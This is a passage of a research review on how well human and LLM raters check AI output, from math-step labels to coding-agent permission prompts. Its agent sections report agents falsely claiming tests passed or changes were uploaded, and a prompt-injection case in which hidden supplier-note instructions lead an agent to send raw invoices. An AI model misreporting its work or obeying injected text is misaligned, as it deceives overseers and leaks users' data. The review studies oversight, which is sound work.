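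When a step is hard to follow, raters can label it neutral instead of working out whether it is correct. Developers often treat this noncommittal-sounding label as approval. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) likewise treats them as free of errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, told raters to mark an error when in doubt, and pairs of raters agreed about 91% of the time. No group received the opposite instruction, so we don't know whether this one made raters more careful.

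Ending the task at the first error also tempts raters to mark an early step wrong, because they can finish a 15-step solution fastest by calling step 2 wrong. If the final answer is wrong, the developer can't tell from the verdict alone whether the rater picked the right step. The checks that Lightman and colleagues used can expose this because they record which steps are actually wrong.

Raters who must label every step of a solution can still avoid checking some of the reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used step-by-step labels for solutions to Olympiad problems, and any step derived from a mistake also counted as wrong. After finding one mistake, a rater could mark every later step wrong without checking which ones depended on it.

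Raters can also compare a solution with the known answer instead of following the argument. Evidence for this comes from LLM judges. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight LLM judges look for errors in physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, seeing the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions the judges caught by 30 percentage points. It didn't help when the final answer was right but a step was wrong. The researchers then gave seven judges the solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, and the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage points.

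Human raters may not react as strongly, but they often have the same information. Raters at DeepMind had full reference solutions. OpenAI's raters had only the final answers, because the researchers didn't want to bias them toward one method. Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faults in 16 of the 99 they examined closely, all from a well-known benchmark.

### How often experts miss the error

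In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in math to find the first error in solutions by 12 open models. The experts hesitated so much on hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed.

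Among the hardest problems that were kept, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the sound solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty ones. Some of that gap is inevitable, because experts who all find a solution faulty can still disagree about which step contains the error. Agreement on "no error" also doesn't prove that the experts read the solution closely.

Fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong final answer and a verdict of "no error". That is reassuring, although the experts would have known from the reference answers that something was wrong. There was no equivalent check on solutions with right answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest problems. Stronger models make fewer such errors. Yeadon and colleagues found an error in 24 of 154 right-answer solutions by three frontier models, and the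 error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24.

Experts agree much more on whether a solution is wrong than on where it goes wrong. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six people judge the same 18 solutions. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had two experts judge 180 solutions to university-level problems.

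| Agreement between two experts | Yeadon and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an error | 86% | 89% |
| The exact step where it first occurs | 43% | 53% |
| That step or the one next to it | 64% | 77% |

When experts disagree, they often choose neighboring steps, and both choices may be defensible. But a reward model trained on exact steps would learn from labels that another expert would often have put on a different step.

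A 2025 project, *The Open Proof Corpus* by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, gives a rough error rate for verdicts on whole proofs. Its 13 judges, mostly former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them had graded. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

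(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked. The true rate is probably higher, because two judges can easily overlook the same subtle error and therefore agree.

### Labels without raters

Expert labels are expensive, so computers now do much of this work. In the most common method, Monte Carlo estimation, a model finishes a solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the known answer. This method would approve step 2 of the rice solution, because a model that continues from 1/4 will almost certainly get $3. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the label measures the model's chance of reaching the answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), the method can also approve a wrong step that the model later corrects.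 That study used about 23,000 GPU hours to label roughly a million steps this way.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from three sources. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on finding the first error in the *ProcessBench* solutions, combining its accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. They also had each model pick the best of eight solutions.

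| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Right answers among its picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (OpenAI's dataset) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors and worst for picking right answers, though the differences in the last column are small. A reward model that penalizes faulty steps will sometimes reject a solution with a right answer, which counts as a failure when the test is picking right answers. A developer who used only that test would see no benefit from the raters' work.

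But human labels lost their advantage when Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions in which the LLM judge and the Monte Carlo method located the error at the same step. A reward model of the same size, trained on these solutions without any human step labels, scored 73.5 at finding errors.

If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program verifies every step, so the check doesn't depend on a rater who may get tired or trust a step because the last one was sound. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into formal statements and reviewed them by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations.

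Human readers can also report errors that aren't there. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examines reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, and finds no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result. One reviewer reported a mistake, then withdrew the report after learning that software had dropped a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF.

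### What human step labels are still for

Human step labels now serve largely to test and correct automatic judges. Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours of human work labeling 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. A large reward model that scored 78.3 at finding errors on *ProcessBench* scored only 37.3 on the harder solutions they labeled. Weaker LLM judges marked nearly every step correct, as a hurried rater might, but they did so because they lacked the ability to judge the steps.

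Fang and colleagues had experts check the decisions of an LLM judge that reviews each solution eight times and rejects it after a single objection. The experts found a substantive error in 8.7% of the solutions it accepted and judged 18.1% of those it rejected to be sound. Researchers also have people label individual actions in an AI agent's run.

Sometimes experts check only what a machine has flagged, which saves a lot of reading but means they can't find the errors it missed. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors reported by an AI judge and upheld 26. The other three were flagged because the AI's proof left out a case that a human proof covered. The experts also looked at a random sample of the proofs that took a different route from the human one, which gave them a chance to catch errors the judge had missed.

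### Do steps force reading?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to judge either whole solutions or single steps and then counted the errors they missed. The closest test, by Yeadon and colleagues, used LLM judges. The judges identified the exact first error in 19.6% of faulty solutions when they saw one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and in 26.1% when they saw the whole solution at once. Asking for more verdicts did not by itself improve checking, though hiding the later steps may have hurt the judges' accuracy more than the extra verdicts helped it.

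For human raters, step labels probably do more to break the reading into parts than to make raters do it. They help a willing rater see where to look next and show the developer where an error is, but an unwilling rater can press "positive" ten times almost as easily as once. Golden questions with known errors give raters a stronger reason to read.

The best solutions for this purpose have a correct final answer and a wrong middle step. When the final answer is wrong, a rater who knows the correct one can tell there is an error without reading the steps. In the rice solution, the final answer of $3 is correct, so a rater can find the mistake only by reading step 2.

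## Do written reasons, edits and AI-suggested errors prevent shortcuts?

A rater can mark a step "positive", choose a response or give it a score with one click. A developer can ask for more work as well. In the rice example, the rater might have to explain why B is better, rewrite whatever is wrong with it, or check a list of errors that an AI has suggested.

### Answering to someone

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify your judgment to someone else. Tetlock and Mellers review the research for intelligence agencies in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* and find mixed results. In some experiments, accountable people estimated probabilities better and took evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously. In others, they became more defensive and were more easily distracted by cues that had little to do with the right answer.

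That distraction matters for AI ratings because surface cues are often weak evidence of quality. A rater who has to write a reason will find "well organized, covers four methods" easier to write than a sentence about bacterial toxins.

The effect also depends on the audience and on what people must answer for. People who know their audience's views may shift what they say to match. A rater who has learned that reviewers like the phrase "clear and detailed" can supply it without thinking any harder. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it was right. Asking raters for written reasons is a form of process accountability, while testing them with golden questions is a form of outcome accountability. Critics worry that process accountability becomes a ritual in which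 people work on looking rigorous instead of on the problem.

### Pasting in the evidence

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested a form of written reason that is harder to fake. Crowd workers judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. One version of the task required only a label, while the other also required workers to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Both versions paid five cents, and the researchers compared the labels with existing expert judgments.

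| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers, corrected for chance | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the gain in accuracy came from asking for them. Much as Kittur and colleagues did with their own gain, the researchers attribute it to the effort of faking an answer and the fear of being checked.

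The two extra seconds apply only to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. These workers made up 8% of the workforce and supplied about half the judgments. Beginners took longer while they got used to pasting excerpts. In an earlier study by other researchers, where trusted annotators marked every important phrase in movie reviews, giving reasons doubled the time.

The 15-point rise in accuracy is also odd because experienced workers spent almost no more time. The two versions may have attracted different people, since anyone hoping to click through without reading had good reason to avoid the one that demanded more work for the same five cents. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, reanalyzed the data that remained after some had been lost. They found that accuracy was higher with excerpts among both beginners (74.7%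 versus 61.5%) and experienced workers (78.5% versus 63%). Differences in experience therefore don't explain the gain, though differences in conscientiousness still might.

*ER-Test* (2022) removed crowd workers who submitted low-effort answers, then found agreement of 0.74 when workers gave only labels and 0.70 when they also marked an explanation. The tasks differed, and agreement isn't accuracy, but the result hints that asking for explanations may help mostly when careless raters haven't already been removed.

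### Reasons for approving

An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it's irrelevant, because the useful part might be elsewhere on the page. Kutlu and colleagues saw workers struggle with this. Some who judged a page irrelevant pasted in a sentence summarizing what it was about, while others typed "N/A".

With AI output, the same problem arises when raters approve an answer. No single sentence can prove that the whole long answer is right, so a rater who accepts it can paste in almost anything. A rater who rejects it has to find the sentence that proves it wrong, the one about leaving rice out overnight. Letting raters approve answers without giving a reason would make this worse. Kutlu and colleagues considered a similar exemption for pages judged irrelevant, but feared that workers would choose that label to save effort.

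Comparing raters' excerpts doesn't reliably identify careless raters either. When the researchers discarded judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with anyone else's, the accuracy of five workers' combined judgments rose from 92% to 96%. But workers who all copied the opening lines would pass this filter, and Kutlu and colleagues cite a later experiment in which it lowered accuracy.

Reasons in the rater's own words are even harder to check. Some workers asked for a text box, but the researchers kept to excerpts because a computer can confirm that an excerpt appears on the page, and because free-form reasons tend to include a lot of irrelevant text. Wu's participants also wrote fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made, so a written reason is weak evidence about the original judgment.

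Reasons seem more useful when another person reads them. In another version of the task, one worker gave a label and an excerpt, and four others saw both before confirming or changing the label and saying why. Combining all five workers' labels gave 96% accuracy, compared with 92% for five people working separately with excerpts. In the pilot studies, one worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search about adopting a dog but pasted in text about dogs that needed a new home. The next worker noticed the contradiction and corrected the label.

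### When a chatbot writes the reason

Asking raters for written reasons assumes that they write the reasons themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that 33% to 46% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize medical abstracts.

In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tried to stop workers from using language models. They randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to combinations of requests and obstacles. With no restrictions, language model use was about 28%, as estimated by the classifier. Directly asking workers not to use a language model and showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy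 together cut this to 16%. Asking people to summarize "in your own words" had little effect.

The precautions had drawbacks. Among summaries the classifier labeled as human-written, those by workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the important keywords. Blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues that a worker has pasted in a chatbot's answer. It would also rule out the pasted excerpts that McDonnell and colleagues used, although a page could let raters highlight the text instead.

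A buyer who judges written reasons by how good they sound may reward raters who had AI write them. The summaries classed as machine-written kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for those classed as human-written, and were also more similar to one another.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched 712,930 submissions with the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, rather than guessing from the text. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise in more than three years.

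The two results are compatible. Summarizing an abstract is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, whereas Sehgal and colleagues counted studies of every sort. They also saw only ChatGPT histories, so they could have missed help from other AI services, which about three-quarters of the people who donated histories used more than once a month. Explaining a preference between two long responses is probably closer to the summarizing task than to a typical survey. In their data, longer tasks had higher odds of AI help, which is a bad sign for formats that rely on demanding more from raters.

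Dropping the written part of a task wouldn't stop workers from using AI, because about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't screen those. Workers who used AI also ran little risk, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 they had ruled on where the instructions clearly prohibited AI. But 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so tracking people across many tasks could catch most of the AI use.

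Researchers who collect free text often rely on hunches to spot AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 of these researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. Most of the 44 cited an AI-like style or suspiciously fast work. Judging by style is unreliable because it penalizes people who write like chatbots and misses workers who tell the chatbot to write like a person. Speed is better evidence of low effort, whether or not the worker used a chatbot.

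A rater can use a chatbot without taking a shortcut, for example by asking it to explain a technical term and then judging the responses properly. But if the rater pastes in both responses and copies the chatbot's verdict, the responses have been evaluated by an LLM, and the developer is paying a person for that LLM's judgment.

### Rewriting the response

A rater needs to know more to correct an answer than to complain about it. They can call the advice about overnight rice doubtful on a hunch, but to replace it they have to find out how soon rice needs to go in the fridge. Yu and colleagues trained a model on such corrections, but their experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the editing.

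The easiest acceptable edit is a small one. Suppose the rater tidies a heading in the long rice answer, and the developer pairs the new version with the old one as "better" and "worse". Both versions still contain the dangerous claim, so the pair teaches the model about headings but not about food safety. Requiring a minimum number of changed words wouldn't help much. It could rule out the most valuable edit in the batch, which might only insert "not", and a rater could meet it by having a chatbot reword every sentence without correcting any errors.

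Adding subtle bugs to code is an editing task that is harder to fake, because it is difficult to do without understanding the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), contractors added such bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each one as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They were supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

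The contractors then compared several critiques of the code they had altered. Because they knew of at least one serious bug in it, they could judge the critiques on more than style. Raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug. The altered code could also serve as golden questions. Its weakness is that people don't introduce quite the same kinds of bugs as models do. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and generally more severe than the natural ones that raters had already caught.

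### Starting from an AI's critique

McAleese and colleagues collected those comparisons to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on faults in an answer. It caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute this first to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, then to the difficulty of the bugs. The short reviews may be a sign of satisficing, or the contractors may have noticed fewer problems to comment on.

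The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in non-code tasks. Any second reader might have found some of them, but the result still suggests that raters can miss a lot of errors in work they approve.

The AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques contained more real problems and more imaginary ones, so a developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept. When contractors started from a critique that the AI had already filled in, they often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the AI alone, with fewer false alarms. The contractors evidently helped by removing bad comments. Adding a comment also takes more effort than deleting one, since it requires finding a bug rather than just clicking.

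### Starting from marked errors

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) measured how much work such suggestions save. Professional translators used ESA with or without a GPT-4-based tool marking errors first. The translators could change the marks, and they gave the final score themselves. The researchers also planted nonsense words and deliberately left them out of the tool's marks.

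| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Planted nonsense marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored below the original | 86% | 76% |

Zouhar and colleagues point out that the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. But the tool had already made most of the marks, and the time per segment fell by only 10%.

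The planted nonsense provides mixed evidence that translators were paying attention. Those with AI marks were more likely to mark it, even though the tool hadn't, so they weren't just approving the tool's suggestions. But they were less likely to lower the score. They accepted 84% of the tool's marks in the document before the nonsense and 73% in the document after it, so they had noticed that the tool could be wrong.

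When the AI tool marked no errors in a segment, translators added none 88% of the time. The researchers infer that the tool rarely misses errors, and suggest skipping these segments to save nearly a quarter of the budget. But translators could equally have assumed that unmarked segments were correct.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional raters MQM marks to revise without telling them where the marks came from. The marks were the rater's own, a colleague's, or from one of two automatic systems. Automatic marks cut the time by 12% for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% for English-to-German. They also brought raters' marks closer to those that people had produced by revising human marks, which the researchers used as the best available standard.

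That gain may come partly from taking a second look. The people who revised the automatic marks came from the same small group that had already rated those segments from scratch. When raters simply reopened their own marks, they marked additional errors equal to 30% to 41% of their original count.

The time savings were probably small because the automatic systems marked too little. In this study by Riley and colleagues, people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems did, so raters still had to search the text. Zouhar and colleagues used one of the same two tools, but in their experiment it marked about three times as many errors as unaided translators. How much a suggestion adds evidently depends on how thorough the rater would have been without it.

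### Accepting wrong suggestions

Riley and colleagues also added false errors by marking random words as major mistakes, though no human rater had objected to them. Raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in the English-to-German ones. Most raters kept a smaller share than these averages, but one kept 78.8%.

A persuasive explanation can encourage raters to take shortcuts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged sentences with help from an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters who had no help. But this combination was also the most effective at keeping raters from ignoring the assistant when it was right. Showing the evidence without the verdict might keep some of that benefit, because raters would still have to reach their own conclusion.

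Suggestions can also make raters agree for the wrong reason. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with AI marks. They treat this as an improvement and attribute it to everyone starting with the same errors in mind, but a shared starting point would raise agreement even if the tool were wrong. In a very small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI-written critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average changed little, but most of the disagreement disappeared. The critique may have settled real questions or only anchored everyone to the same number.

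Any bias in the AI's suggestions can pass into the human ratings in this way. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favor translations by GPT-4, because the tool that marked the errors ran on the same model. When raters rely on a model's suggestions, a developer who collects their ratings as training data is partly collecting that model's output, labeled as human judgment.

A developer can test whether raters are checking by planting mistakes in the AI's suggestions. False alarms, like the ones Riley and colleagues used, reveal raters who accept whatever the AI marks. The developer can also leave some errors unmarked to find raters who read only what the AI marks. Such a rater could delete every false alarm and still miss the sentence about overnight rice if the AI hadn't flagged it.

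## What do raters do when they must judge an AI agent's long run of work?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, taking one action after another until it marks the job as done. Judging its actions is a little like judging the steps of a mathematical solution, but an agent may take hundreds of actions, and they can change real files and accounts. The agent usually finishes by writing a summary of what it did.

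Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make its recipe app warn users when cooked rice has been out of the fridge for an hour. The agent reads some files, edits three of them, runs a few commands and reports, "Added the rice warning. All tests pass." A rater can look at four things.

| What the rater looks at | Rough cost | Easiest shortcut | What the rater could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Under a minute | Accept it because it sounds finished | Anything the agent left out or got wrong |
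| The finished app | A few minutes | See that there is a warning | The warning appears after ten hours, not one |
| The changed lines of code | Minutes to hours | Skim for tidy code | The agent never ran the tests |
| The full record of actions | 20 to 40 minutes or more | Read the agent's comments and skip the rest | One harmful action among hundreds |

The first three costs are estimates, and the last comes from studies in which people annotated agents' records.

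### The agent's own summary

A rater who reads only the agent's summary lets the agent choose the evidence. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the work such summaries cover in 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

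That figure isn't alarming by itself, because a summary has to be shorter than the record and few developers want to hear about every file the agent opened. The unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files but never running them. Another said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the record contained no upload. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the record for 36. They had picked the claims to cover a range of verdicts from an LLM judge, so the result can't be used to estimate the share of all claims that are unsupported.

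The summaries also gave little warning of trouble, leaving out only slightly more of the work in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. When an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to be closer to the plan than the work was. A rater who checked the summary against the plan could therefore be reassured by a match in the very sessions where the work had gone differently. The measure behind this result is coarse, because it sorts everything into six types of action and most summaries make only a few claims.

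Language models acting as judges can accept an agent's false account of its own work. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then tested 12 LLM judges on them. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it called successful had failed. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim.

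People can make the same mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI, describes a participant who read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

One remedy is to hide the agent's prose. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". The classifier did worse in testing when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Human raters might also judge better if they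 saw the actions before the summary, though a result from a language model may not apply to people.

### Reading the full record

Few people could read the full record of a long run word for word. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with software experience had to mark every error in 148 runs. The raw logs averaged about 287,000 tokens for runs that searched for information and 617,000 for runs that fixed software. The annotators took 30 minutes per search run and 40 per software run, while reading the logs in full would take about 14 and 31 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

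The annotators weren't necessarily careless. A few enormous logs raise the averages, and much of a raw log is formatting or text that a careful reader can skip. But the annotators had to decide what to skip, and a fixed fee of $12.66 per run gave them a reason to skip more.

Four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours per run. Each log was divided into units, and the checkers changed about 5% of the units in the runs they reviewed. Deshpande and colleagues treat this as a sign of high agreement, but only 29% of all units contained an error, so an annotator who marked nothing would have been right about the other 71%. A later critique, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), found that annotators had placed related errors inconsistently and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked.

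Finding the cause of a known failure is also slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When from 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each record, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. They sometimes had to visit the websites the agents had used to check whether information was missing or an agent had overlooked it. The work took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per record, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. The researchers had already excluded many of the longest records as too hard to annotate.

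Annotators agree much more about whether a run succeeded than about where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on success or failure for 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of students looked for the step that caused a failure:

| What the two annotators had to agree on | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which agent or role was responsible | 66.1% |
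| The exact step | 40.3% |
| A step within five of each other | 50.3% |

In 38.1% of the pairs, the two answers were more than 20 steps apart. These annotators were often looking at different parts of the run, whereas mathematicians who disagree about the first error in a solution often choose neighboring steps.

One reason may be that people notice the symptom before the cause. For *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers estimated the agent's chance of success at different points in a run. Separately, a person with a software background read 40 runs, 30 of which had failed, and marked where any had gone wrong. This annotator rarely marked a successful run, but put most marks where the chance of success had already fallen or wasn't changing. In the app example, a rater might mark the moment when the warning fails to appear, even though the agent edited the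 wrong file 50 steps earlier. The study had only one annotator, so we can't tell how common this is.

Published figures can also overstate how much raters agree. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept only the 86 runs in which at least two of three annotators chose the same step, then reported agreement on those runs. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude drafted the labels for failed coding runs, and two people then reviewed each one. The reviewers' agreement was high (kappa of 0.78 to 0.94), but some of it may come from starting with the same draft.

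A model's draft judgment doesn't always save raters much time. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) only had to check errors that an LLM judge had flagged, but still took 20 to 30 minutes per run. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) could see a model's verdict and took 8 to 12 minutes. They agreed with the model only 60% to 65% of the time, so they weren't just approving its verdicts.

### A better view of the record

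A clearer display might help when records are too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

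The researchers then designed a page that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence in the record. Twelve new participants judged whether the agent's answers were right, using this page for some tasks and the ordinary record for others. Correctly rejecting an answer took them 230 seconds on average with the new page and 271 with the ordinary record.

Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new page and 72.9% without it, but the page didn't help people catch more wrong answers. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, a false positive rate of 46%. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new page (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6).

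The page showed a green check mark beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's record, even if the agent was mistaken. Like a summary, the page repeated the agent's account of its own work, and the check marks may have made that account more convincing. In an earlier round, participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked "reasonable". They were judging the outline of the work without checking how the agent had carried it out.

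### One click, many times

A user can also judge an agent while it works. Many agents stop before a risky action and ask the user to approve or deny it. This format favors approval, because one click lets the work continue, while refusing delays it and may require more instructions. The user also sees very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts show a raw command on a single line.

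Such a command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The researchers studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both). Reports of accidents can't show how often people approve commands safely.

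Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier post. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

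### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate could mean that users aren't paying attention, or that the agent mostly asks to do sensible things. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A careful user who approves every safe request and one dangerous one has an approval rate of 99.1%. A careless user who approves every safe request and nine dangerous ones has a rate of 99.9%. The two rates are almost the same, even though the careless user let through nine times as many dangerous actions.

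Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they neglect the individual requests, since people can reject a plan as a matter of taste and most commands are probably safe.

Planted requests provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Growing fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the fastest clickers.

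The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, the quality of the proposed command can't explain why 86% of testers approved it, because the command was dangerous. The experiment is strong evidence that people can click through these prompts without judging them, though developers working on their own code could approve dangerous commands at quite a different rate.

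Anthropic also compared real sessions its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic didn't assign sessions to the two modes at random, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

To measure attention, a developer could randomize where in a session a planted request appears. The developer could also record response times, since nobody can check a 200-character command in half a second, and track how often users undo actions they approved.

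Users who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems. Anthropic's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people adjusting their settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

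### Changing what the prompt shows

One-click approval can work better than it did in Anthropic's experiment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) kept one-click approval but changed the information that came with it. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

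Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
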